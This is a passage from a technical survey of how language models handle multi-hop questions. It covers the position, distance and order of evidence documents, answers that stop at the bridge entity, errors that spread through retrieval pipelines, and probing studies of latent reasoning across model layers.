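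Tests of larger models with a single gold document also suggest that thinking helps. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved that document through five of 20 positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 for GPT-5.2, both without thinking. Thinking made DeepSeek-V3.2's scores more even across positions. However, the models didn't have to combine evidence, because each question needs only one document, and that document was easy to find because the distractors came from other, randomly chosen questions.

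Thinking doesn't remove every position effect. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a maths problem among other, unanswered problems in an input of 8,000 tokens. With thinking on, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved all 50 problems when the target came last but only 68% when it was in the middle. MiMo-V2.5-Pro dropped from 100% to 44%. Adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought both models back to within 4 points of their scores with the target last. However, the experiment moved the task rather than the evidence, so the drop may reflect ambiguity about which problem to solve.

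Long reasoning can also make it harder for a model to find evidence in its input. *RecaLLM* (2026) examined cases in which models had correctly solved a maths problem and then had to look up a value in a dictionary in their input. They often failed to reproduce the right value, and long inputs made this worse. The second hop of a multi-hop question requires a similar lookup, because the model learns what to look for only after resolving the first.

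### Does distance matter?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the distance between gold documents hardly matters. On MuSiQue, changing the distance within a bucket moved scores by 1.87 points on average, while changing the bucket moved them by 8.31. Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, had come to the opposite conclusion using GPT-3.5 and the open model MPT-7B. These are their results for two-hop MuSiQue questions with 20 documents, where an answer counts as correct if it contains the reference:

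| Positions of the gold documents | GPT-3.5 (%) | MPT-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 56.23 | 30.35 |
| 5 and 6 | 43.45 | 18.85 |
| 10 and 11 | 41.21 | 20.77 |
| 15 and 16 | 43.93 | 26.52 |
| 19 and 20 | 52.72 | 36.42 |
| 1 and 5 | 53.83 | 24.92 |
| 5 and 10 | 40.89 | 20.93 |
| 10 and 15 | 38.18 | 22.20 |
| 15 and 20 | 45.21 | 27.64 |

The models do better on average when the two documents are adjacent, but two of the adjacent placements have both documents at the start or end of the input, and none of the separated ones do. Without the placements that include the first or last position, GPT-3.5 averages 42.9% for adjacent documents and 39.5% for separated ones, and MPT-7B averages 22.0% and 21.6%. Separating the documents therefore lowers GPT-3.5's average by about three points and barely changes MPT-7B's, while position alone makes a difference of 15 points or more. GPT-3.5 also does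 nearly as well with the documents in positions 1 and 5 as in positions 1 and 2, which again suggests that having a document at the start of the input helps a lot.

Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025), in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, also found that Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy generally dropped as gold documents were placed farther apart, though it dropped less after fine-tuning. They kept the last gold document at the end of the input and put up to five distractors between each pair of gold documents. But wider gaps also move the other gold documents from the end towards the middle, so position could explain the drop.

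Distance may matter more in longer inputs. In *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2024) spread ten relevant items through about 32,000 tokens and randomised where the first one appeared. The larger models mostly did well wherever a tight cluster of items appeared in the input, but they did worse when the items were far apart. On a code-completion task, scores varied by 20% to 30% depending on the spacing. Zhang and colleagues may have seen so little effect because their gaps were much smaller, at only a few short documents. Most of the tasks here involve collecting items rather than following a chain, so the losses look more like failures to find evidence than failures to combine it.

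In natural documents, the distance between two pieces of evidence can also reflect a difference in subject. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) reports that the difference in meaning between two evidence pages predicted difficulty better than the number of pages between them.

### Does order matter?

Most current language models read their input under a causal mask, which prevents each token from using later ones. If the passage on "Turn Me On" comes before the one on "Happy Pills", a model processes the songwriter's name before it has read that the performer is Norah Jones. Huang and colleagues therefore tested MuSiQue questions with the gold documents in the order of the hops and in reverse. They also fine-tuned versions without the mask on the input, so that documents could use one another in both directions. These are some of the results:

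| Model | Original order (%) | Change, hop order | Change, reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning first | 44.60 | −0.25 | −0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning first | 36.24 | +2.03 | −2.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 58.05 | +1.41 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned without the mask | 62.96 | +0.33 | −1.45 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 47.33 | +2.19 | −2.44 |

Among the models that weren't fine-tuned on MuSiQue, only the Flan-T5 family showed a consistent effect of document order. Fine-tuned models scored higher when the documents followed the order of the hops. Removing the causal mask, which stops a model from using later tokens when it processes earlier ones, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by about five points and halved the gap between the two orders. But the mask can't be the whole explanation, because Flan-T5 reads its input in both directions and had the largest gap in the table.

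Meng and colleagues found a more consistent effect, with reverse order always worse. But they measured it only on questions that Gemma had answered correctly despite failing the first sub-question. Almost any change to the input can only lower the score on questions a model has already got right, so this selection may exaggerate the effect of order, though it doesn't rule out a real one.

### What a distractor test has to hold constant

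In the same experiment, Meng and colleagues also put distractors between the two gold documents, either on topics similar to the first-hop document or chosen at random. Scores fell as they added more distractors, but each one also lengthened the input and moved the gold documents further apart. With the number of distractors and the order of the hops held fixed, related distractors lowered scores more than random ones, so length and distance can't explain the whole loss.

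Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, controlled length more carefully. They removed distractors from MuSiQue's 20 passages and lengthened the remaining passages with surrounding text from the same Wikipedia articles. This kept the total length the same and the text needed to answer the question in similar positions. Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 improved by up to 10% with fewer passages, while Qwen2 hardly changed.

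The replacement text also introduced fewer competing subjects, so the number of documents was not the only difference. When Levy and colleagues used random Wikipedia paragraphs as distractors instead, the larger models did better with more documents. The distractors' similarity to the question therefore seems to matter more than the number of documents.

A test of how a distractor's content affects a model should therefore change only the distractor's text. The input length, the number of documents, the position and order of the gold passages, and the position of the question should stay the same. Tian and colleagues found that two models did much worse when the question came only after the context, and the multi-hop studies differ in where they put it. Zhang and colleagues put it before the documents on MuSiQue but after them on NeoQA. Huang and colleagues put it after the documents, and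 Meng and colleagues put it both before and after them.

The distance between gold passages is harder to isolate, because changing it means moving at least one of them. Experimenters can average over many starting positions, as Tian and colleagues did, or measure each position's effect separately and subtract it.

For moving passages to test sensitivity to position, the model must also need them to answer. Huang and colleagues removed the first-hop document from questions whose first fact Qwen2.5-7B could not supply without it. The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 63.9% to 36.2% on two-hop questions but rose slightly, from 56.2% to 57.2%, on four-hop ones. Moving a document that a model can do without will have little effect, so a model that skips a hop will seem robust to position.

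## Answers given before the last hop is resolved

*Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025) uses the two-hop question "Who is the grandchild of Dambar Shah?" as an example. In one passage, Dambar Shah is the father of Krishna Shah, and in another, Krishna is the father of Rudra Shah. A model that answers "Krishna Shah" has read the first passage correctly but returned the bridge entity instead of the final answer, Rudra Shah.

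This is the simplest form of premature attribution, the same mistake as answering "John Lennon" to the question about *Imagine*. The mistake is much easier to see when a question asks for the county of someone's birthplace and the model returns the town, because the answer is the wrong type.

A model can also accept an answer of the right type without checking every hop. Nguyen Phu and colleagues describe a MuSiQue question about how San Diego's urban area ranks within California. The question names neither place, so a system has to get San Diego from the band Pathology, and California from the song "Still Swingin'" and its performer, Papa Roach. ChainRAG, which searches for one sub-question at a time, found San Diego and Papa Roach but missed the passages on Papa Roach's home state and on the urban area. It answered "2nd", apparently San Diego's rank among cities, but the correct answer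 was "third-largest".

A model may also accept an unsupported intermediate answer and build every later hop on it, so each later step can look sound on its own.

### How one wrong bridge spreads

Nguyen Phu and colleagues' own system, HyperProve, made this mistake on a four-hop question:

| Hop | Correct answer | HyperProve's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | California | California |
| 2 | Samuel Brannan | Francis J. Banfield |
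| 3 | Sacramento | New York City |
| 4 | Rio Linda | New Jersey |

HyperProve resolved the first hop correctly. At the second, it accepted Banfield, a plausible person whom the evidence didn't support. At the third, it followed evidence about Banfield to New York City instead of following Brannan to Sacramento, and at the fourth, it found "New Jersey" in the facts around New York.

The system's design explains why nothing corrected the error. After each search, a language model marks the sub-question as answered or unanswered, with instructions to accept an answer only if the evidence directly supports it. Once the model had accepted Banfield, HyperProve put his name into the next sub-question and used it to choose which stored facts to search from. Each hop also runs a fresh search, meant to let the system recover from a wrong starting point, but the query for that search already contained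 Banfield's name. The final step combines the sub-questions' answers without rereading the passages, so it could not check Banfield against them.

HyperProve goes back to the passages only if it has marked a sub-question as unanswered. This happened on 7.9% of two-hop questions, 12.0% of three-hop questions and 26.5% of four-hop questions, or 123 of 1,000 in total. The system's accuracy was 71.6%, so about 284 answers were wrong. Even if all 123 of those questions ended in wrong answers, about 161 errors, more than half, were on questions where HyperProve had marked every sub-question as answered. Some of these errors may come from a bad set of sub-questions or an overly strict judge.

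Other systems have the same weakness. Bacellar examined 50 questions for which BridgeRAG failed to retrieve both gold passages. The most common cause, at 38%, was a wrong bridge entity at the first hop. The mistake also predates large language models. *Hierarchical Graph Network for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2019) describes a reader model that started from the song "5:15" and moved to the film *Tommy* instead of *Quadrophenia*.

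Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, compared answering in steps with answering the whole question at once. They gave Llama-3.1-70B all of MuSiQue's 2,417 development questions with their passages. In one condition, the model reasoned about the full question ten times, and the most common answer counted. In the other, it answered MuSiQue's own sub-questions in order, ten times each, and each distinct answer went into the later sub-questions with a weight equal to its frequency. For a chain with one bridge, the probability of a final answer *y* is

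*P*(*y*) = Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *P*(*b*) *P*(*y* | *b*)

where *b* runs over the bridge entities the model proposed. If the model names the right bridge in six samples out of ten and then gets from it to the right answer nine times out of ten, the correct path contributes 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54.

| Hops | F1, full question | F1, sub-questions in order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71.7 | 74.2 |
| 3 | 67.3 | 70.6 |
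| 4 | 57.7 | 49.9 |

Answering in steps helped slightly on shorter questions but lowered scores by almost eight points on four-hop ones. The prompt probably made this worse, because it required the model to accept earlier answers even if the passages contradicted them, and never to refuse. When the model reasons about the full question, it can still discard an intermediate answer that doesn't help it resolve the next hop.

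The repeated samples also help to locate errors. Liu and colleagues traced each wrong final answer to the first wrong step whose inputs were all correct. In 70% of cases, this was also the intermediate step on which the model's samples agreed least. With only a few steps to choose from, guessing would also find the faulty step fairly often, but the result suggests that a system could pause at an uncertain intermediate answer before using it in the next step. Nguyen Phu and colleagues propose something similar for HyperProve but haven't tested it.

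Models sometimes get the final answer right despite getting an intermediate one wrong. When Liu and colleagues gave models the correct sub-questions and asked for all the answers at once, this happened on 172 of the 2,417 questions for GPT-5 and 142 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the intermediate answers may have been marked wrong only because of their wording. In the other cases, the model presumably didn't get its final answer from the steps it wrote down. The models rarely got only the final answer wrong. GPT-5 did so on 23 questions and Claude on 7.

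### Counting hops taken and hops required

To find out how often models stop short, Yadav and colleagues compared the hops in a model's written reasoning with the hops the question requires. They count a hop as the use of one new document, however much the model takes from it. Their categories are as follows:

| Hops taken | What the reasoning does |
|---|---|
| As many as required | Gets every hop right |
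| As many as required | Uses a wrong document, entity or relation in at least one hop |
| Too few | Gets right the hops it takes |
| Too few | Leaves out hops and gets others wrong |
| Too many | Completes the required hops, then adds irrelevant ones |
| Too many | Puts irrelevant hops before or among the required ones |
| Any number | Misunderstands the question from the start |

Annotators also recorded whether the model had used all the necessary documents and whether it was "overthinking", which means adding needless detail or checking the same entity or relation more than twice. An earlier scheme had only four labels, and annotators had trouble telling concise reasoning from reasoning that stopped too soon.

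The researchers sampled 240 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue and gave them to six models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, and four smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They annotated all 1,440 outputs by hand and kept 1,080 after removing examples whose passages lacked the answer.

Taking too many hops was a more persistent fault than taking too few, in every model and on every dataset. On MuSiQue's four-hop questions, irrelevant hops before or among the required ones were the main problem in 73% of outputs from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 45% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yadav and colleagues show the rates of too few hops for each model and dataset only as bars in a chart, so the size of the difference is hard to state. They report that incomplete reasoning rarely led to a correct answer.

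This result weighs against the claim that models mostly fail by answering too early, but the hop count misses some premature answers. HyperProve's path through Banfield has exactly four hops, so it would count as having the right number of hops, with some wrong. A model can also take too many hops, visiting six documents without opening the one it needs, and still answer before resolving the last hop. The category for too few but correct hops also includes right answers reached by a shortcut, which an earlier draft of the scheme separated from wrong answers.

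Liu and colleagues provide a larger count with newer models. They asked nine models to write out the full set of steps for each MuSiQue question, with sub-questions, answers, evidence and the links between steps. A program then compared the result with MuSiQue's own steps. These are the shares of the 2,417 questions on which the main fault was missing steps, and on which the model added extra ones:

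| Model | Too few steps (%) | Extra steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.1 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5 | 6.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.4 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 20.7 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.9 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.4 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.7 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 34.7 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.6 | 1.7 |

For the two strongest models, extra steps were several times as common as missing ones, and roughly half of the extra steps did no harm. For most of the others, missing steps were the bigger problem, and the shortfall grew with the number of hops. Llama-3.1-70B was on average 0.6 steps short on three-hop questions and 1.1 short on four-hop ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote slightly too many steps regardless of the number of hops.

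The smaller models' results seem to conflict with those of Yadav and colleagues, who found too many hops even in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, perhaps because the two studies counted different things. Yadav and colleagues counted every document a reasoning model visited in its written reasoning, including detours. Liu and colleagues counted the steps in a finished plan, which can omit detours and merge two real hops into one sub-question. A short plan is therefore weaker evidence of a premature answer than it seems, and a long trace does little to rule one out.

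### Where four-hop chains break

With an annotated answer for every step, researchers can test each hop separately. Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, built 967 four-hop questions for this purpose, each with at least one step of arithmetic or counting. One example starts from the author of the play *Candida* and ends with an Irish political party:

1. Who wrote *Candida*? Bernard Shaw.
2. What was his country of citizenship? Ireland.
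3. How many different three-member committees can a group of seven candidates form? 35.
4. Which party in Ireland dates from 35 years before 1968? Fine Gael.

The fourth step needs the answers to both the second and the third. Ten annotators spent about 300 hours checking 1,172 candidate questions and rejected 205 of them.

Models answered from memory and chose among four options. The table gives their accuracy on each step when they had the correct answers to the earlier steps. The "product" column is the product of the four accuracies, which is the expected score on the full question if a model needs every step and its errors are independent.

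| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Product | Full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct answer | 85.6 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 66.1 | 41.7 | 49.2 |
| GPT-5.4, written reasoning | 93.8 | 95.7 | 92.7 | 79.6 | 66.2 | 70.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct answer | 90.6 | 88.3 | 87.5 | 68.5 | 47.9 | 55.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, written reasoning | 93.6 | 95.9 | 93.4 | 80.1 | 67.1 | 73.1 |
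| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, direct answer | 89.4 | 87.4 | 86.0 | 66.2 | 44.5 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, written reasoning | 94.4 | 96.3 | 91.7 | 78.4 | 65.4 | 72.6 |

All three models do much worse on the last step than on any other. Gu and colleagues conclude that later hops are inherently more fragile. But the drop may have little to do with position, because the last step is often a harder kind of question. In the *Candida* example, the last step requires the founding date of a party and a subtraction, whereas the first requires one well-known fact. Putting the same kinds of sub-question at different positions would show whether position itself matters.

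Gu and colleagues also measured how far errors spread by having models continue from their own earlier answers. Without written reasoning, the models' average error rate at step 4 was 33.0%, compared with 28.3% when they were given the correct earlier answers. Inherited mistakes therefore add 4.7 percentage points, and most errors at this last step would happen even with correct earlier answers.

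Multiple-choice options may help a model answer correctly even when it misses a step. The options in the *Candida* question are Fine Gael, the Labour Party, Fianna Fáil and Sinn Féin, so a model that took Shaw for an Englishman could work out that the question is about Ireland. HyperProve had no such hint after it settled on Banfield. The options may also explain why most full-question scores are above the product. Another possible reason is that a model's errors cluster on the same questions, which leaves more questions with no errors.

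### How often is the wrong answer the bridge entity?

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often current models return a bridge entity as the final answer. MuSiQue has the data for such a count, because it lists the answer to every sub-question. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026) already uses those intermediate answers to check whether retrieved text mentions every entity on the path. Comparing each wrong final answer with them would produce the count. It should separately report questions whose bridge entity has the right type, like the one about Dambar Shah, since a bridge entity is a plausible answer mainly in those questions.

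The available error counts cover related errors but do not isolate answers given before the last hop. Tao and colleagues matched wrong answers to planted false chains, but those answers are not entities on the correct path. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) sorted 100 wrong MuSiQue answers from a 7-billion-parameter model that uses a search tool. In 48, the search had returned irrelevant passages, and in only 7 the model had the correct context but still committed to a wrong answer. An answer that gives the bridge entity could fall into either category, depending on whether the model had already found the passage for the next hop.

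### Does longer reasoning help?

Written reasoning helps models finish a chain when they know the facts in it. Gu and colleagues grouped their questions by how many of the four sub-questions a model got wrong when asked separately. When a model got all four right, it answered only about 60% of the full questions correctly without written reasoning, and written reasoning added 21.9 points. The gain shrank with each additional sub-question the model got wrong, and with three wrong, written reasoning lowered accuracy by 0.7 points.

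Scores can also understate the benefit of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved by almost 18 points on the multiple-choice version when it reasoned, but its exact match on open-ended answers fell from 20.7% to 14.8%. Gu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the final answer was often inside long prose, where the scoring program couldn't extract it.

The effect on skipped steps is less clear. With thinking switched on, Qwen3-32B answered Liu and colleagues' sub-questions much better, and its F1 rose from 41.9 to 57.9. The share of required steps it recovered also rose slightly, from 86.3% to 87.8%. But the share of questions with too few steps rose from 15.4% to 20.7%, while extra steps became half as common. Thinking seems to have made the plans shorter, sometimes by dropping or merging a step that MuSiQue counts as necessary. The plan doesn't show what the model did in its thinking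 before writing it.

Extra reasoning can prevent a premature answer only if it can still change the answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) made models answer at intermediate points in their reasoning and found that the answer often settles early and that much of the later text doesn't change it. An early answer can be right, but *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) looked only at wrong answers, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on multiple-choice questions about images. It scored the options at the start of the reasoning and after each quarter. In 33.8% of the errors, the wrong option was leading by the midpoint and stayed ahead. In the rest, the model settled on its wrong answer during the second half.

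*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested one open model on a single question about whether to walk or drive. The model gave the wrong answer, "walk", in 194 of 210 runs. A thinking budget of 4,096 tokens barely helped, and 85% to 100% of sampled answers were still wrong, depending on the prompt. Every answer was wrong when the required format made the model state an action early in its reply.

None of these three studies used multi-hop questions. A multi-hop version could measure how likely the model is, at each point in its reasoning, to answer with the bridge entity or the correct answer. This would show whether a model that returns "Krishna Shah" never attempted another hop, or wrote the hop out after its answer was already fixed.

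Questions with more hops may also require a kind of reasoning that a model wasn't trained on. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* reports that accuracy drops sharply when a task needs more steps than the training examples did, even if the procedure is the same.

Long reasoning often accompanies wrong answers, too. Yadav and colleagues found overthinking in 36.7% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's MuSiQue outputs and 61.7% of those from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 22.1% and 26.5% on the easier 2WikiMultiHopQA. They describe overthinking as a systematic cause of wrong answers, but a hard question could produce both the overthinking and the error, and their annotations can't separate the two explanations. Separating them would require testing the same model on the same questions with different limits on reasoning length.

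## How hops are resolved or skipped inside the model

A language model can complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" with "Yoko Ono" without writing any intermediate step. The output doesn't show whether the model first identified John Lennon as the performer. If it did, researchers call this latent reasoning, and they look for signs of it in the numbers the model computes before its first word.

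The model splits the prompt into tokens and turns each one into a long list of numbers called its hidden state. These states pass through a series of layers, 32 in Llama 3 8B and 80 in Llama 3 70B. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, then a network called an MLP adjusts each state separately, often adding facts learned in training. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's state to choose the next token.

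Information only moves upward through the layers. If "John Lennon" first appears at layer 20, the layers below can't use the name to choose the next token. A model that writes out "John Lennon" doesn't have this problem, because the name goes back in at the first layer.

Researchers use probes to find out what a hidden state contains. The logit lens applies the model's output step to a state from an intermediate layer and shows which tokens that state makes most likely. Patchscopes copies the state into a placeholder at the end of a second prompt, which briefly describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung. If the model then describes John Lennon, the copied state evidently encodes him.

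### The bridge first, then the answer

Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes on six open models. For each model, they compared questions it answered correctly with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts, a failure whose frequency researchers call the compositionality gap. They looked for the bridge entity at the token "Imagine" and for the final answer at the last token, "is". These are the results for three of the models:

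| Model | Full question | Bridge found (%) | Mean first layer | Answer found (%) | Mean first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | right | 46 | 8.9 | 74 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | wrong | 46 | 11.9 | 40 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | right | 63 | 27.1 | 86 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | wrong | 57 | 29.2 | 50 | 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | right | 75 | 5.4 | 80 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | wrong | 78 | 4.9 | 65 | 13.6 |

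On average, the bridge appears in earlier layers than the answer in all six models. Biran and colleagues also stopped "is" from drawing on "Imagine", seven layers at a time. Together with the probes, this showed information passing between the two tokens in 78% to 97% of the correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers.

They conclude that the lower layers resolve the first hop and the upper layers the second. This would explain how a model can know both facts and still fail. If the bridge entity, "John Lennon", emerges late, only the upper layers are left to find his spouse, and they may not store that fact. The timing only partly supports this explanation. The bridge entity emerged later in the failed questions in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 13B.

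A stronger test is back-patching, which gives the model a second chance to use its lower layers:

1. Run the question and save one token's hidden state from a later layer, such as layer 20.
2. Run the question again and put the saved state in the same token's place at an earlier layer, such as layer 5.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and check the answer.
4. Repeat with other pairs of layers, and count the question as repaired if any pair produces the right answer.

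This corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the token. For Llama 3 70B, the rate was about 57% at either token.

These rates are generous because a question counts as repaired if any one pair of layers produces the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, about 39% of the questions would count as repaired. Luck is unlikely to explain everything, since the successes cluster in particular layers, and at the last token they come mostly from moving a state from a late layer to an early one. But the rates measure how often at least one pair works, not how often a model would improve if it used the method. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching isn't practical without a way to choose the layers in advance.

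### When the answer appears before the bridge

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, dispute that models resolve hops in the order of the layers. They applied Patchscopes to questions of up to four hops that Llama 3 8B and an older model, GPT-J-6B, had answered correctly. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, where they probed for the first bridge at the subject token and the answer at the last token. The final column covers only questions for which the probe found both the bridge and the answer.

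| Hops | First bridge, mean first layer | Answer, mean first layer | Answer appears first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 37.2 |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 69.8 |

On four-hop questions, the answer usually appears before the first bridge, which is hard to explain if each hop has to wait for the one before. The answer also came first in more than a third of the two-hop questions that Liu and colleagues counted. They write that they observe no inversion in two-hop questions, but this is true only of the averages.

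The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. GPT-J's averages don't show the same inversion. Its first bridges first appear at layer 5.37 and its four-hop answers at layer 9.47. Patchscopes is also unreliable in early layers, where the model may produce a common country or city at random. Because the measure records an entity's first appearance, one chance match can make the entity seem early. When Liu and colleagues discarded the 90% of outputs least similar to the question, the answer still came first on Llama 3's four-hop questions, but by less than one layer on average.

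They propose that the early layers recall many related facts at once, including some from later hops, because the wording of the whole question makes those facts likely. Attention in the deeper layers then picks out the answer. On this account, a model that can recall each fact on its own can still fail in two ways. Given the full question, the early layers may recall the later facts too weakly, or the deeper layers may not favor the right answer enough over the other candidates. Back-patching would work because it strengthens the early recall, not because it gives the model more layers in which to use a bridge entity it resolved late.

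To test whether the early recall affects the answer, they replaced single hidden states with states from a run in which noise had scrambled the question's subject. In GPT-J, replacing early states at the last few tokens lowered the right answer's probability more than replacing states at the subject. In Llama 3 8B, replacing those early states had much less effect than replacing states at the subject. This fits poorly with their account, because Llama 3 shows the clearest inversion. Its early layers may contain the answer without contributing much to the final answer.

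### Facts stored in the wrong layers

Back-patching should help under either account, so its success doesn't show which one is right. Training a small model from scratch gives clearer evidence, because the experimenter knows exactly which facts are in the training data and in what form. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model on facts about invented entities. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some of the facts were used in its two-hop questions.

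The model eventually answered new two-hop questions about that subset perfectly. It also improved on questions whose first fact came from outside the subset, but it stayed near chance when the second fact came from outside, even though it had learned both facts.

The lower layers had formed the bridge entity by layer 5, so a missing bridge entity did not explain the failures. When the model answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output. The upper layers therefore never learn to look up that fact, as a second hop requires. Zhang and colleagues supported this explanation by using a linear formula to predict the final layer's state from layer 5. The fit was almost perfect for single facts but much worse for two-hop questions, where the upper layers have more to do.

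Two changes largely fixed the failures. In the first, the researchers trained the upper layers further on the missing facts, which they fed in as hidden states instead of words. In the second, they made the bottom four and top four layers share weights and had the model pass its states through them twice. This loop in effect builds back-patching into the model, since a bridge entity from the first pass reaches a full set of fact-finding layers in the second.

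This is good evidence that the problem Biran and colleagues describe can occur and can persist however long training continues. In a large model's training data, most facts appear in many contexts, so the upper layers have more chances to learn them, and the division between layers is probably less strict.

### Skipping the bridge

A model can also reach "Yoko Ono" by a shortcut. If "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" often occur together in its training text, it may link them directly, so no layer has to represent John Lennon.

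*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) used the logit lens to look for the intermediate result in tasks that apply one operation after another, and suggests that models often succeed without a visible intermediate step. In Llama 3 3B, the strength of the intermediate result accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in accuracy (*r*<sup>2</sup> = 0.22). A model may also use several routes at once. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) describes predictions as possible mixtures of word association and genuine multi-hop reasoning, so finding the intermediate result doesn't rule out a direct link between the question and the answer.

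Researchers can instead choose questions for which a direct link is unlikely to exist. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, illustrate the shortcut to avoid with the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could correctly answer "the United States" simply by associating an American actor with her country.

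The SOCRATES dataset excludes every question whose first and last entities appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents, which left 7,232 questions. The evaluation also excludes questions that a model could answer with the first entity removed, and responses that included the intermediate step. Its measure, latent composability, is the share of the remaining questions that a model answers correctly when it knows both facts.

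| Bridge entity | Questions in SOCRATES | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6 | 84.5 |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| All types | 7,232 | 8.4 | 7.6 |

The other bridge types are universities, with 58 questions, and cities, with 33. Yang and colleagues consider both groups too small for firm conclusions.

The overall scores almost entirely reflect the year questions, which make up 96% of the total. They would be very different with a more even mix. The country scores are also narrow, since 123 of the 166 country questions ask for a national anthem. Yang and colleagues removed universities whose names give away the country, but the language of a name could still be a clue.

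Even so, the gap between countries and years is too large to dismiss. It also appears inside Mistral 7B, where Patchscopes found the bridge more often when it was a country than when it was a year. Yang and colleagues speculate that models see facts about countries together more often in training. Models have little trouble with years when they can write out their steps. GPT-4o's composability over the whole dataset rose from 7.6% to 92.8% when it did so.

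Average latent composability was about three times as high on a similar set of questions without the filters, so much of the apparent success in less careful tests may come from shortcuts.

For most models, Yang and colleagues could only approximate the training data. OLMo 7B's training data is fully public, so they could confirm that no training sequence contained both the first entity and the answer. They followed 110 questions for which OLMo could recall both facts at some point in training and a correct answer was unlikely to be a guess. It answered 13 of them correctly at some stage, and in 12 of those cases it learned the separate facts first. Latent reasoning can evidently emerge from ordinary training, though it rarely did in this model.

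Another way to rule out direct links is to teach a model invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tunes models on synthetic facts that never appear together, then asks questions that combine them. This removes the need to search billions of documents, but facts learned this way may be harder to combine than facts that appear repeatedly in ordinary text.

### Guessing among chains in the prompt

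When the facts are in the prompt, the model doesn't have to remember them, but it does have to choose the right ones. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wrote short chains of facts with made-up names, such as a species that belongs to a genus that belongs to a family, and asked which family the species belongs to. Llama-2-7B did well with a single chain. Adding a second, unrelated chain halved the probability of the right answer. With more chains, the model gave the right ending about the same probability as each wrong one.

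To see how such guessing could arise, Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer model on prompts with five chains. For roughly the first 400 training steps, it learned to choose an ending at random. They found that it did this by raising the score of every entity that comes second in a fact and lowering the score of every entity that comes first. A genus comes first in one fact and second in another, so the two effects cancel out. A family only comes second, so all five families end up with the same high score, and the model picks the right one about a fifth of the time.

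After about 800 training steps, accuracy rose abruptly to almost 100%. The model now used its second layer to go from the species in the question to its genus, and its third layer to go from the genus to the family. Guo and colleagues simulated this step-by-step mechanism alone, with three adjustable numbers. The simulation reproduced the sudden improvement but not the earlier period of guessing, which supports the idea that the two mechanisms develop separately.

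They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 prompts, each with one correct chain and one distractor chain. Afterwards, the model gave the right answer with high probability even when the prompt contained five chains. A model that had only learned to choose between two endings would probably not do this. But the evidence that Llama-2 uses the same mechanisms as the three-layer model comes from its pattern of answers, which other mechanisms could also produce.

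This kind of guessing may also explain some of the wrong answers that Tao and colleagues matched to the end of a planted false chain.

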